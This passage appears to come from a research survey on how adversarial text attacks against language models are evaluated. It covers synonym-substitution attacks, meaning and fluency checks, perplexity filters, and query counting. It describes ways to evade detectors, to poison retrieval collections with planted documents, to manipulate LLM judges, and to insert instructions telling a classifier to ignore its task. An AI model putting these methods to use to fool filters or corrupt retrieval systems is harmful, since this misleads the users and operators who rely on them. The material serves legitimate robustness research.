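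The counts of bad synonyms are probably too high. Software chose the sense of each original word, and its mistakes count against the attack. WordNet's synonym sets are also narrow, so a replacement outside them can still work well in a particular sentence. Chiang and Lee did not ask people to judge the thousands of candidates that fell into no category. The comparison between types of replacement depends less on how WordNet groups words, and it shows a weakness that no choice of threshold would remove.

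### Cosine similarity of sentence encodings

A sentence encoder turns a whole sentence or passage into one vector. If u is the encoding of the original text x, and v the encoding of the altered text x′, then their similarity is

Sim(x, x′) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

For example, the vectors u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3) have a similarity of 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Real encodings have hundreds of numbers. TextFooler, HQA-Attack and several other attacks use Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, according to the survey of methods in Tonni, Faustini and Dras's *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*.

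The encoder's scores have a correlation of 0.782 with human ratings on a standard test of sentence similarity. A version of BERT trained for this task reaches 0.865. But the pairs of texts an attack produces are unusual because they are identical except for a few words.

Chiang and Lee tested the encoder on pairs of this kind. They took news stories that TextFooler had attacked and replaced between one and ten of the words it had changed, using one type of replacement at a time. Antonyms lowered the similarity score by about as much as synonyms did. Random common words still left it at roughly 0.80 or above, while attacks often use a threshold of 0.85 or lower. The scores for different types of replacement overlapped so much that no threshold could separate valid swaps from invalid ones. Other encoders behaved the same way, which Chiang and Lee attribute to training that seldom requires an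 encoder to distinguish sentences that share most of their words.

The length of the text also affects the score. In these tests, as in TextFooler, the encoder compared only the changed word and the seven words on either side. Scores were even higher when it compared the full texts, because unchanged words made up more of the input. A similarity of 0.95 is therefore weaker evidence that a 200-word review has kept its meaning than that a single sentence has.

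The encoder's mistakes are also more common in an attack than a test on random pairs would suggest. The program tries many candidates and keeps one that changes the target model's answer while the similarity score stays high. Changing what the text says is one of the easiest ways to change the answer, so the search tends to find changes of meaning that the encoder misses.

### Entailment models and language models as judges

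Two texts are equivalent if each entails the other, and running an entailment model in both directions tests this directly. A well-trained model should detect a "not" or a reversed comparison that barely changes the cosine similarity. But entailment models are vulnerable to the same attacks. When Morris and colleagues ran TextFooler with its original settings against BERT models trained on two entailment datasets, it succeeded on 94.5% and 95.1% of the examples. Some of those successes will have involved real changes of meaning, but rates this high still make it doubtful that entailment models can judge synonym swaps reliably.

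Sharma and colleagues check whether the text keeps its meaning by instructing a large language model to judge entailment. Calling the model at every step would take too long for attacks that generate thousands of candidates, so those attacks use the cosine between sentence encodings during the search and the entailment test at the end to decide whether the attack counts as a success. This is better than using one score for both purposes, because a text that scores well only because of a flaw in the encoder still has to pass a different kind of check.

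A language model used as a judge can follow a precise question about meaning, but altered text can mislead it too. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) describes how subtle changes to a text can manipulate the judge's verdict. The danger is greatest when the judge resembles the target model, because an edit that fools one may fool the other.

### Thresholds fitted to human judgement

Morris and colleagues made the first thorough attempt to set these thresholds by asking people. To check what the existing thresholds let through, they first ran TextFooler against BERT on IMDB reviews, Yelp reviews and short film reviews, and GeneticAttack against an older kind of neural network on IMDB reviews. For each combination, they took 100 successful adversarial examples and paid ten online workers to rate each one.

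The workers gave TextFooler's changes an average of 3.28 out of 5 for preserving the meaning, and GeneticAttack's 2.70. Both averages are well below 4, and TextFooler's is close to 3, the middle of the scale, which means "not sure". Morris and colleagues suspect that TextFooler did better because it uses a sentence encoder. For a typical example, only about five of the ten workers chose the most popular answer.

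The wording of the question affects people's ratings. Earlier studies often asked how similar two texts were, but Morris and colleagues argue that people call two sentences similar if they share most of their words, even when the meanings differ. They instead highlighted the changes and asked their workers whether those changes preserved the meaning. This may partly explain why their ratings were less favourable than those in earlier papers.

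To check grammar, they ran both versions of each text through LanguageTool, a free program that applies thousands of hand-written rules. It found more errors in the altered version for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of GeneticAttack's. People rarely make some of these errors. Across 3,115 examples, "a" or "an" appeared before a plural, as in "a grates, lanky flick", 20 times in the originals and 294 times in the altered texts.

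In another test, workers read short film reviews and judged whether each was real or computer-altered. They were right 69.2% of the time, when random guessing would have given 50%. They identified 57% of the altered reviews and wrongly suspected 18.6% of the real ones. None of ten workers suspected a review that began "payne has created a beautiful canvas", but six suspected TextFooler's version, "payne has fabricated a sumptuous canvas". Tonni and colleagues later replaced this yes-or-no question with degrees of suspicion.

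Morris and colleagues then looked for thresholds that readers would accept. They first showed people pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other would generally preserve the meaning of a sentence. They used the answers to set a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9 between word vectors. Keeping that minimum, they generated altered texts at five thresholds for sentence similarity, from 0.95 to 0.99, and had ten people rate each of 100 texts per threshold. At 0.98, the readers on average agreed that the meaning was the same.

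The resulting attack, TFAdjusted, searches the same way as TextFooler but applies both new thresholds and rejects any swap that LanguageTool marks as an error. The table compares the two attacks and gives TFAdjusted's success rate when one of its three filters is missing.

| | IMDB | Yelp | Short film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning rating, TextFooler | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 |
| Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 |
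| Success rate, TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% |
| Success rate, TFAdjusted | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| TFAdjusted without the word threshold | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% |
| TFAdjusted without the sentence threshold | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
| TFAdjusted without the grammar checker | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% |

On the two entailment datasets, success fell from 94.5% to 7.2% and from 95.1% to 14.8%. The altered film reviews also became harder to spot, with workers guessing correctly 58.8% of the time. The word threshold caused most of the drop in success. Without it, the attack succeeded on more than half the texts in every dataset, even though every altered text had a sentence similarity of at least 0.98. This fits Chiang and Lee's findings on the weakness of sentence encoders. The grammar checker barely affected success.

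Morris and colleagues used the same method to settle whether TextFooler searches better than the older GeneticAttack. GeneticAttack uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered texts and combines the best of them, while TextFooler's search is greedy. Jin and colleagues had reported higher success rates for TextFooler than Alzantot and colleagues had for GeneticAttack, but TextFooler also had looser limits on how much the meaning could change, so the difference might not have come from better search.

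When both searches used TextFooler's limits on 1,000 short film reviews, the genetic algorithm succeeded on 95.0% and TextFooler's greedy search on 91.1%. With TFAdjusted's limits, the figures were 12.0% and 10.6%, a gap small enough to be chance. TextFooler's apparent lead had therefore come from its looser limits. But TextFooler needed far fewer queries under those limits, averaging 77 per review against the genetic algorithm's 3,226.

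They also tested whether training on the altered texts would make a model more robust. From 9,595 short film reviews, TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples and TFAdjusted only 825. Adding either set to BERT's training data did not make it significantly more robust over five training runs, which agrees with the findings of Alzantot and colleagues but not those of Jin and colleagues.

The evidence does not fully support Morris and colleagues' conclusion that BERT and similar models are fairly robust to synonym substitution when the attack has to preserve meaning and grammar, because strict thresholds also remove valid adversarial examples. TextFooler fooled BERT by changing "this could be a passable date film" to "this could be a presentable date film", which most readers would probably accept. TFAdjusted found no successful attack on that review. The 10.6% success rate reflects only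 what one greedy search found under strict automatic filters, so valid adversarial examples may exist for many more reviews.

Chiang and Lee raise the opposite objection, that TFAdjusted still lets bad examples through. High thresholds for word similarity favour other forms of the same word, so many of its successes are changes like "Skip the film" to "Skip the films". LanguageTool often misses the ungrammatical ones. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news texts in which it found no errors and changed an average of 4.37 verbs per text to the wrong form. LanguageTool reported an average of 0.97 errors per text. TFAdjusted's perfect grammar score is partly an artefact, because LanguageTool both filtered its examples and scored them.

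The thresholds of 0.9 and 0.98 may not suit other attacks. The 0.98 threshold applies to a BERT encoder trained to score similarity, while TextFooler uses the Universal Sentence Encoder, and two encoders can give the same pair of texts quite different scores. The procedure for choosing a threshold is easier to reuse than the numbers. *On Quality of Generated Adversarial Examples and How to Set Attack Contraints*, a documentation page for the TextAttack software library, recommends that researchers derive their thresholds from human evaluation.

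### What other readers found

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, had people check adversarial examples on a larger scale while building AdvGLUE, a set of test questions. They ran automatic attacks on five language tasks and kept about 10% of the resulting examples. They say in their summary that around 90% of the examples changed the meaning or misled the human annotators, but their account of the filtering doesn't support a claim that strong.

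Software removed 60–80% of the examples before anyone read them, because they failed to fool other models or changed more than 15% of the words. Neither fault shows a loss of meaning. Five people then labelled each remaining example. Of these, 30–40% failed because fewer than four people agreed on a label, and another 20–30% failed because the agreed label differed from the original. Human readers therefore rejected 50–70% of the examples they labelled, which is still very high for texts that attack programs had counted as successes.

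Deliberate misspellings preserved meaning better than synonyms did. On film reviews, annotators' agreement about the altered texts was 0.50 for TextBugger, which inserts typing errors, and 0.20 for TextFooler, which substitutes synonyms, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Readers can usually work out what a misspelled word was meant to be, but they can't recover the original word from a wrong synonym.

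Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, surveyed 378 people about nine word-substitution attacks on reviews of up to 50 words. Participants labelled 71.86% of the altered reviews correctly, compared with 88.78% of the originals, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points of the errors. Participants also rated whether the altered text preserved the original's meaning, on a scale where 1 was "no", 2 was "somehow" and 4 was "yes". The average rating was 2.11.

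The results differed widely between attacks.

| Attack | Source of replacement words | Readers who gave the correct label | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGA, a faster GeneticAttack | Counter-fitted embedding | 84.2% | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted embedding | 85.9% | 2.47 |
| PWWS | WordNet | 74.8% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | BERT | 71.1% | 2.07 |
| BAE | BERT | 55.4% | 1.7 |
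| CLARE | Masked language model | 55.4% | 1.7 |

With two possible labels, 55.4% is little better than guessing. BAE and CLARE use a language model to find words that fit the surrounding sentence, and "dull" fits "a ___ film" as well as "moving" does. Readers labelled TextFooler's reviews almost as accurately as the originals but rated the preservation of meaning about halfway along the scale, much as Morris and colleagues' workers had, so a text can keep its label while losing some of its meaning. FGA scored above TextFooler here, though GeneticAttack had scored below TextFooler in 2020. Neither ranking is secure, because the two studies used different reviews and FGA is a modified version of GeneticAttack.

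Dyrmishi and colleagues also found that changing more words lowered the ratings for meaning but had no measurable effect on whether readers chose the correct label. Limiting the number of changed words therefore helps somewhat to preserve meaning, but it does not ensure that readers will still choose the correct label. The texts in the study were all short and labelled for sentiment, which a single adjective can decide.

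The results are different for long texts. Guo and colleagues asked ten volunteers to label reviews that five label-only attacks had altered to fool BERT. They used 50 reviews from each dataset for each attack. The next table shows the volunteers' accuracy and the average similarity scores from the Universal Sentence Encoder.

| Attack | Short reviews: similarity | Short reviews: correct label | IMDB: similarity | IMDB: correct label |
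|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLA | 0.747 | 62.8% | 0.855 | 64.4% |
| TextHoaxer | 0.842 | 66.0% | 0.937 | 88.6% |
| LeapAttack | 0.844 | 67.5% | 0.923 | 86.9% |
| HQA-Attack | 0.854 | 65.2% | 0.899 | 88.3% |
| LBA | 0.869 | 70.4% | 0.975 | 90.6% |

Within each dataset, the attacks with the lowest and highest similarity scores also had the lowest and highest human accuracy, respectively. The scores are therefore somewhat useful for ranking attacks on the same texts, but they are a poor guarantee that any single text keeps its meaning. Where the average score was 0.869, volunteers still chose the wrong label about three times in ten. Guo and colleagues do not report the volunteers' accuracy on the original reviews, so some of these errors may be unrelated to the attacks.

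They also had GPT-4o label reviews altered by attacks that used fewer queries. It correctly labelled 66.2% of the short reviews altered by LBA, compared with 91.5% of the originals. For the longer IMDB reviews, it correctly labelled 91.9% of the altered versions and 93.3% of the originals. GPT-4o's results are close to the volunteers', although the two sets of texts differed. Long reviews probably keep their label because they repeat their verdict in several places, so a few bad synonyms do not outweigh the rest.

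### Whether paraphrases by language models do better

A program that rewrites whole sentences can avoid the faults of word-by-word replacement, because it can choose words that fit the sentence's meaning and adjust the grammar around them. Early paraphrasing programs gained little from this. One of them rewrites sentences to fit a chosen grammatical pattern. In the AdvGLUE checks, the filters removed 89.5% of its film reviews, compared with 90.6% of TextFooler's. On one of the entailment tasks, annotators agreed no more about its sentences than about TextFooler's.

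Modern language models appear to preserve meaning better, at least as rated by other language models. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (2026) studies style changes that mislead language models acting as judges. A model was instructed to rewrite texts without changing their meaning, and GPT-5 rated how well it had followed that instruction on a scale from −1 to 1. Rewrites that turned a text into a bulleted list or made it wordier scored 1.000. Changes of sentiment scored 0.887, and changes that made the text sound more authoritative scored 0.717, perhaps because an appeal to authority adds a claim the original did not make.

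These ratings are little help in judging word substitution, because GPT-5 rated no synonym swaps and its scale has no fixed relation to cosine similarity or to a reader's score out of five. They do show that the type of rewrite affects whether a text keeps its meaning. Changing the tone can alter a text's claims even when the instructions forbid it, but reformatting leaves them intact.

Sharma and colleagues do not rely on instructions alone. In one of their attacks, a language model proposes new wordings of a question and a second model compares each with the original. The search then maximises

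R = S_hall − λ(1 − S_eq)

S_hall counts how many of five signs of an unfaithful answer a judge finds in the target model's reply. S_eq is 1 if the new question is equivalent to the original and 0 if not. The penalty weight λ is large, so a question that changes the meaning scores badly no matter how many signs the judge finds. The penalty is necessary because the model that proposes the wordings may introduce ambiguity or add subtle hints, either of which could easily change what the question asks.

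With equivalence enforced in this way, Sharma and colleagues report that reworded questions made models less faithful to the passage they were given, by up to 50% for GPT-5 mini. Morris and colleagues, by contrast, saw attack success collapse when they tightened their thresholds. Rewording whole sentences gives the attacker many more candidates that preserve the meaning, so a strict test need not reject nearly all of them. The two studies also used different tasks and models, and Sharma and colleagues had a language model judge equivalence instead of a panel of readers.

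Paraphrases that have passed an equivalence check probably keep meaning better than the word substitutions of 2018 to 2020, most of which only had to pass a loose cosine threshold. It is unknown how much of the improvement comes from better writing and how much from the stricter check. To find out, researchers would need to show the same readers both kinds of changes to the same texts and ask them the question that Morris and colleagues asked.

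## Fluency: whether the changed text reads naturally

Attack papers usually treat fluency as a single requirement, but some measure it with a grammar checker and others with a language model or a panel of readers. A text that passes one of these tests can fail another.

### Four properties under one name

A text is grammatical if it follows the rules of the language, and probable if a language model assigns high probability to its words in that order. It is natural if it reads the way people ordinarily write, and unsuspicious if a reader has no reason to think a program altered it. A sentence can have one of these properties and lack another.

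| Text | Has | Lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The cellist's tortoise audited a lighthouse. | Grammaticality | Probability |
| The quality of the special effects are superb. | Probability | Grammaticality |
| Loved it. Even Dad, who hates musicals. | Naturalness | Grammaticality |
| An excelent cast waisted on a dull script. | Absence of suspicion | Naturalness |

Neither half of the third text is a complete sentence, but people often write reviews like this. The misspellings in the fourth may slow a reader down, but most readers would blame a careless writer, not a program.

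Which property an attacker needs depends on who or what will examine the text. A phishing email has to get past a spam filter and then convince the person who opens it. Tonni and colleagues point out that security training tells people to look for errors and poor writing, so this attacker needs text that doesn't arouse suspicion. Other attackers may face an automatic filter that rejects improbable text, so they need probable text more than natural text. An attacker who faces neither a human reader nor a filter may not need fluent text.

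### Perplexity

The usual automatic measure of fluency is perplexity, which shows how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a text z made up of n tokens, it is

PPL(z) = exp( −(1/n) · Σᵢ log p(zᵢ | z₁ … zᵢ₋₁) )

Here p is the probability the language model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. Lower perplexity means more predictable text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's uncertainty at each step was, on average, equivalent to a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

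The next table uses invented probabilities and treats each word as one token.

| Sentence | Probability of each word | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| The ending is moving | 0.2, 0.05, 0.5, 0.02 | 10.0 |
| The ending are moving | 0.2, 0.05, 0.005, 0.02 | 31.6 |
| The ending is elegiac | 0.2, 0.05, 0.5, 0.00002 | 56.2 |

For the first sentence, the four probabilities multiply to 0.0001, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 1/0.0001, which is 10. The third sentence is correct but has a higher perplexity than the second, which contains a grammatical error. "Elegiac" is a rare word, so a language model gives it a low probability even where it is the right word. Unusual names and technical terms raise perplexity for the same reason.

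Errors made of common words in familiar combinations often get low perplexity. In "The quality of the special effects are superb", the verb should agree with "quality", but "effects are" is a common pair of words, so the error raises perplexity only a little. Repetition can also lower perplexity, because a phrase that has already appeared several times is easy to predict.

Human readers can be wary of rare words too. Tonni and colleagues reprint a genuine review that calls a film "a formula family tearjerker told with a heavy irish brogue". Five of the ten people who judged it in an earlier study thought a computer had altered it.

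Perplexity is an average, so one unnatural word may barely change it in a long text. Replacing "moving" with "elegiac" makes one word a thousand times less likely. In the four-word sentence, this multiplies the perplexity by 5.6. In a 200-word review with a perplexity of 10, the same change raises it only to about 10.4. Perplexities from different language models aren't comparable, because the models learned from different texts and may divide words into tokens differently.

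An attack can use the same probabilities to steer its search. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that prepares altered texts on a substitute model and adds a penalty for improbable text to the quantity it minimises. In one example, the program altered a news story about Turkey's talks on joining the European Union until the classifier labelled it as business news. Without the penalty, the program produced nonsense such as "Thecom Commission" and "accessrage negotiations". With the penalty, the story was easier to read but reported something quite different, that the "eurozone Union" was holding accession talks with Barcelona.

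They also gave people ten seconds to say which of two texts a program had corrupted. Across more than 3,000 trials, people identified the altered text 76% of the time for this attack and 78% for BAE, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The attacks differ in other ways, so the small gap doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, but people could still usually pick out texts that a program had optimised for probability.

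### How suspicious readers find altered text

Tonni and colleagues used a five-point scale instead of a yes-or-no question. A score of 1 meant "very confident that written by a human with no computer alteration", and 5 meant very confident that a computer had altered the text. They altered short film reviews, averaging 21 words, with four attacks against BERT. Three replace words: TextFooler, BAE and the genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues. The fourth, by Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, misspells words by adding, dropping or swapping letters or by imitating keyboard typos.

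Paid online workers rated 3,015 sentences, a fifth of them originals. No worker saw two versions of the same review.

| Version | Mean suspicion (1–5) | Share rated 4 or 5 | BERT's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.05 | 17% | 90.9% |
| Alzantot | 2.23 | 21% | 43.0% |
| TextFooler | 2.24 | 21% | 16.0% |
| Pruthi | 2.55 | 30% | 51.8% |
| BAE | 2.68 | 35% | 31.3% |

TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy the most and was among the least suspicious attacks, so more effective attacks do not always look stranger. Suspicion ratings for TextFooler and Alzantot differed from those for the original texts by just short of a statistically significant amount, while ratings for Pruthi and BAE were clearly higher. BAE's result is surprising because it chooses words to which BERT assigns a high probability in context, yet this evidently did not make its sentences look human.

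The ranking may not hold elsewhere. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, readers suspected 61.5% of TextFooler's texts and 50.6% of BAE's, the reverse of the order here. Tonni and colleagues could not explain the difference. Alzantot's attack was the least suspicious in both studies.

Turning the ratings into a yes-or-no verdict requires an arbitrary cut-off. If only ratings of 4 and 5 count as suspicion, readers suspected 27% of the altered reviews. If every rating above 1 counts, they suspected 71%. Tonni and colleagues note that the broader count is closer to the 60.3% that Dyrmishi and colleagues found, but it also classes 61% of the original reviews as suspicious, compared with 21.4% in the earlier survey. The closer figure for altered texts is therefore weak evidence that the two scales agree.

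Raters often disagreed. Three people rated each of 315 sentences, and all three gave the same score to only 43. Ratings differed from the middle of the three by 0.61 on average, where 0 is full agreement and 1.33 is the most disagreement possible. In a smaller survey, the researchers told raters that most of the sentences were altered. This raised the average rating from 2.35 to 2.60, but raters still found the original sentences least suspicious and BAE's most suspicious.

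Tonni and colleagues also compared suspicion with eleven automatic measures of how closely an altered text matches its original. The strongest correlation was only −0.138. This makes sense because a reader who sees only the altered text can't know how much of it has changed. Limiting the number of edits may therefore do little to make the text look human-written.

#### Predicting suspicion

The researchers next trained a regression model to predict the ratings. The best version averaged the predictions of BERT, which took the text as input, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The forest used 322 numerical features, which included word vectors, grammar scores, the outputs of programs that detect adversarial text and a suspicion rating from GPT-4, but not perplexity.

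The combined model's predictions had a correlation of 0.515 with human ratings, so they accounted for about a quarter of the variation. BERT alone reached 0.396 and the random forest alone 0.456. Disagreement among readers limits how well any model can do. The combined model's correlation was 0.50 on original reviews and 0.49 on misspelled ones, but only 0.15 on those changed by BAE, which readers found most suspicious.

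GPT-4's rating was useful as a feature but a poor substitute for a human reader. It gave a 4 to a genuine review that predicted most viewers would be "yawning with admiration", and a 1 to TextFooler's phrase "frighteningly plaintive assembly of imagery".

#### Building the prediction into an attack

Tonni and colleagues then added the regression model to TextFooler as a further constraint, rejecting any candidate with a predicted suspicion above 2.5. They chose 23 reviews for which the original TextFooler had produced especially suspicious text and the constrained one had found a better version. For each review, five people chose which of the two versions looked more like human writing. The majority preferred the constrained version for 18 of the 23 reviews, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.011).

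When readers rated the sentences one at a time, the constraint improved the average rating of TextFooler's worst texts from 2.61 to 2.26, which is about the average for TextFooler as a whole. The experiment is small and tested only reviews where the program had found an alternative to which the regression model gave a good score.

TextFooler changed "skirmishes for power" to "intermingled for power" and "artificial suspense" to "synthetic awaited". The constrained program wrote "struggles for power" and "synthetic suspense" instead, and all five readers preferred its version. But some of the preferred sentences were still bad. Readers chose, by three to two, a version that began "oliveira seems to undertaken silent image representation", which is ungrammatical. In a third case, the program changed "boring" to "tedium" in "make chan's action sequences boring". The regression model rated this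 less suspicious than the original, but readers narrowly preferred TextFooler's "uninspiring". The search had found text that the model scored wrongly, as also happens with sentence encoders.

### What automatic fluency scores leave out

Many attack papers report several automatic scores and use no human readers. *SentAttack* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) targets the retrieval model of a question-answering system, which selects the documents most relevant to a query. To move an irrelevant document near the top of the results, the attacker attaches a second document that a substitute model places close to the query, then replaces some words with synonyms.

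GPT-4o-mini rated the fluency of a sample of 32 altered documents from each attack on a scale of 1 to 5. SentAttack averaged 3.77, and MCARA, an earlier attack, averaged 3.81. SentAttack's text had a perplexity of 61.3, compared with 58.1 for MCARA's, and two grammar checkers found 127 errors in SentAttack's text and 138 in MCARA's. With so few documents, these differences are too small to show that either attack produces more fluent text.

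The scores also lack a baseline. The paper reports 127 errors, about four per document, but gives no count for unaltered documents, so the attack may have introduced most of the errors or very few. GPT-4o-mini was instructed to judge only fluency and readability and not to consider "the content, meaning, or whether it is an adversarial attack", so a high rating doesn't show that the document makes sense or that a reader would trust it.

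Attaching one document to another could create an obvious break, so Wei and colleagues also used a next-sentence model, which estimates how likely one passage is to follow another. Altered documents averaged 0.81 and natural ones 0.82. The similar scores suggest that the model would not detect the join, but they don't show whether a person would.

Their worked examples suggest that a person would often notice the changes. To promote a page about the acronym GRIP in searches for the president of a community college, the program attached a dictionary entry for "linger". In another case, "Plaza meaning in Hindi" became "Plaza meaning in Minneapolis", "View the pronunciation for linger" became "View the spelled for linger", and the document reached first place. Both texts in each pair are dictionary pages, which may be enough for a next-sentence model, but neither is related to the query. These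 examples come from a collection of short passages, while the fluency ratings come from longer documents, so the examples show what such scores can miss but not how often they miss it.

When Wei and colleagues raised the minimum similarity for synonyms from 0.80 to 0.90, partly to protect fluency, the share of altered passages that reached the top 1,000 results fell from 64.7% to 38.4%. They did not report fluency at the two settings, so it is unclear how much the stricter minimum improved the text.

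### Filters that reject improbable text

A defender can use perplexity too, by rejecting any text that scores above a threshold. The detection rate is the share of altered texts that the filter catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of genuine texts that it rejects. Lowering the threshold raises both. On a service that handles a million genuine messages a day, even a filter with a 1% false-alarm rate would block 10,000 of them.

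Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, tested such filters at that 1% rate. Their attack uses language models to rewrite a text, check that it still resembles the original, and try again if the target model still classifies it correctly. They compared it with a cruder attack that inserts instructions to ignore the task. The targets were GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, which classified spam, hateful or toxic comments, and false news.

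| Altered text | Caught by whole-text perplexity | Caught by windowed perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent rewrites | 0–23% | 0–2% |
| Inserted instructions | 0–34% | 0–93% |

A windowed filter calculates perplexity separately for each stretch of text, which should stop a long, normal message from hiding a strange passage. It caught 93% of the inserted instructions on one spam dataset and 62% on another, but none in the other five tests. The filter was almost useless against fluent rewrites. A language model writes sentences that another language model assigns high probability to, so the rewritten messages had much the same perplexity as genuine ones.

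Sultana and colleagues also asked a language model whether each text was an attack. It caught every inserted instruction with no false alarms, but missed at least 92% of the fluent rewrites. Some of these rewrites weren't good adversarial examples, because they made hateful comments milder or removed the links and phone numbers from spam. Part of what the filters missed may therefore have been nearly harmless.

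Altered text can be more predictable than genuine text. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write documents that they planted in a question-answering system's collection to make its answers vague. They measured a perplexity filter by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen planted document has a higher perplexity than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On three sets of questions the AUC was 0.548, 0.760 and 0.197, so on the third set the planted documents were usually more predictable than the clean ones.

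The last figure comes from questions about finance, where the planted documents had an average perplexity of 11.4 and the clean ones 20.1. A filter that rejected unusually low perplexity would have scored 0.803 there, but it would also have risked rejecting genuine documents written in plain prose, and it would have done worse than guessing on the other two sets. A defender can't know in advance whether to reject low or high perplexity.

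*PoisonedRAG* (2024) had already reported that a perplexity threshold low enough to catch most planted texts would also flag a large share of clean ones. Each planted text was an ordinary question followed by a passage from GPT-4. The paper names only a tokeniser for calculating perplexity. A tokeniser splits text into tokens but doesn't assign probabilities, so the measurement is hard to reproduce.

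Word-substitution attacks tend to introduce rare synonyms, which makes them easier to detect. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes a detector that replaces rare words with common ones and checks whether the classifier's confidence changes sharply. At false-alarm rates of 1% and 5%, the detector caught 33.6% to 90.0% of altered IMDB reviews and 31.7% to 67.2% of the shorter altered reviews from SST-2, depending on the attack and the rate.

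Those attackers did not know about the detector. *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote* (2021) tested the detector on news stories against attackers who could also query it, and found that it gave little protection. The paper suggests that such an attacker can choose common words. A perplexity filter has a similar weakness, since an attacker can run a public language model and discard improbable candidates before querying the target. The filter still limits the attacker's choice of words, which hinders a program that swaps synonyms more than one that rewrites whole sentences.

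### The single typo

A misspelling can look more natural than a substitution of correctly spelled words. Tonni and colleagues give the example of a review that begins "graced with the kind of social texture and realism". The misspelling attack changed "graced" to "gaced", which they suggest a reader would probably take for a human slip. TextFooler's version begins "complied with the kind of social textures and lifelike", which looks far stranger even though every word is spelled correctly.

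The second version would tend to do better on automatic checks, at least on spelling. Any spelling checker flags "gaced". Perplexity is also likely to rise sharply in such a short text, because that string of letters is rare in a language model's training data. A typo that forms another word is harder for software to catch. In another review, the attack turned "work" into "wok", which a spelling checker that looks up each word separately would accept.

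The word-frequency detector has trouble with misspellings for a different reason. It could not find synonyms for some of the words altered by two misspelling attacks, so *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* (2023) gives no results for it on those attacks. The paper also calls the detector unstable on texts of about 20 words, where it has few words to replace.

Readers found the misspelling attack more suspicious than TextFooler, giving it an average suspicion of 2.55 compared with 2.24. The attack could alter up to half the words in a review, far more than people normally mistype. Tonni and colleagues do not separate reviews with one typo from those with several, so we cannot tell from their ratings whether readers forgive a single typo. Misspellings are also easy to undo, since a defender can correct the spelling before the text reaches the classifier.

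A rule against every new error would exclude even a single typo in places where readers expect typos. A fairer limit would depend on where the text will appear. It would allow about as many mistakes in an altered review as genuine reviews on the same site contain, but almost none in a bank's letter to its customers.

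## Model calls: how they are counted, saved and limited

Published query counts for the same attack differ, even though a program can simply count its calls. For TextFooler against BERT on IMDB film reviews, Jin and colleagues reported an average of 1,134 queries per review, while *BufferSearch* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reported 694. Guo and colleagues reported 733 for the same reviews but did not name the target model. On short film reviews, published averages for TextFooler include 77, 110 and 145. Settings such as how close in meaning a synonym has to be explain part of the difference, but the method of counting can also change the figure a great deal.

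### What goes into the count

Suppose an attacker runs a program on five reviews, with a limit of 200 queries for each. The program succeeds on four of them, after 40, 50, 60 and 130 queries, and fails on the fifth after using all 200. Of these 480 queries, 48 repeat a text the program has already sent. The attacker also used 1,000 queries to the target model to train the program before the attack.

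| What the attacker reports | Calculation | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Median, successes only | Middle of 40, 50, 60, 130 | 55 |
| Mean, successes only | 280 / 4 | 70 |
| Median, all texts | Middle of 40, 50, 60, 130, 200 | 60 |
| Mean, all texts, without repeats | 432 / 5 | 86.4 |
| Mean, all texts | 480 / 5 | 96 |
| Queries per success | 480 / 4 | 120 |
| Mean, all texts, with training | 1,480 / 5 | 296 |
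| Queries per success, with training | 1,480 / 4 | 370 |

Every figure from 55 to 370 correctly describes the same five runs, but which one matters depends on the attacker. Queries per success matters to an attacker who can try many texts and needs only a few to work, because it includes the queries used on failed attempts. An attacker who needs one particular text to work is more concerned with the chance of success within the query budget, which none of these averages gives.

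Leaving failures out of the average makes an attack appear to need fewer queries, because it excludes the hardest texts, but including them makes the average depend on the query budget. If the attacker had allowed 1,000 queries per review and the attack on the fifth had still failed, the mean over all texts would have risen from 96 to 256, while the mean over successes would have stayed at 70.

An attack can also have a low average query count because it stops early without succeeding. Lv and colleagues tested random.CS, an attack based on random sampling, against BERT on IMDB reviews. It used only 125 queries per review but left BERT with 62.8% accuracy, while BufferSearch used 502 and reduced accuracy to 11.7%.

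Whether to count repeated queries depends on the target model. If it always gives the same answer to the same text, the attack program can store each answer and never send the same query twice. If the answers vary, the attacker may need to repeat a query to check that an error was not a fluke, and those repeats should be counted.

Training queries are easier to overlook because they do not belong to any one text. A fair count divides them among all the texts the attacker later attacks. In the invented example, training adds 200 queries per review, but it would add only one per review if the attacker attacked 1,000 reviews. Queries to a substitute model on the attacker's own machine don't count, since the budget covers only queries to the target.

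### The cost of a greedy search

A greedy search such as TextFooler's needs one query for the original text, one for each word it deletes and one for each replacement it tries. If the text has n words and the program tries k candidates at each of m words, the cost is

Q = 1 + n + m × k

If the attack tries 8 candidates for each of 4 words in a 20-word review, it makes 1 + 20 + 32 = 53 queries. If it tries 8 candidates for each of 10 words in a 300-word review, it makes 1 + 300 + 80 = 381. The actual number is lower if the program skips very common words or filters out some candidates before querying the target.

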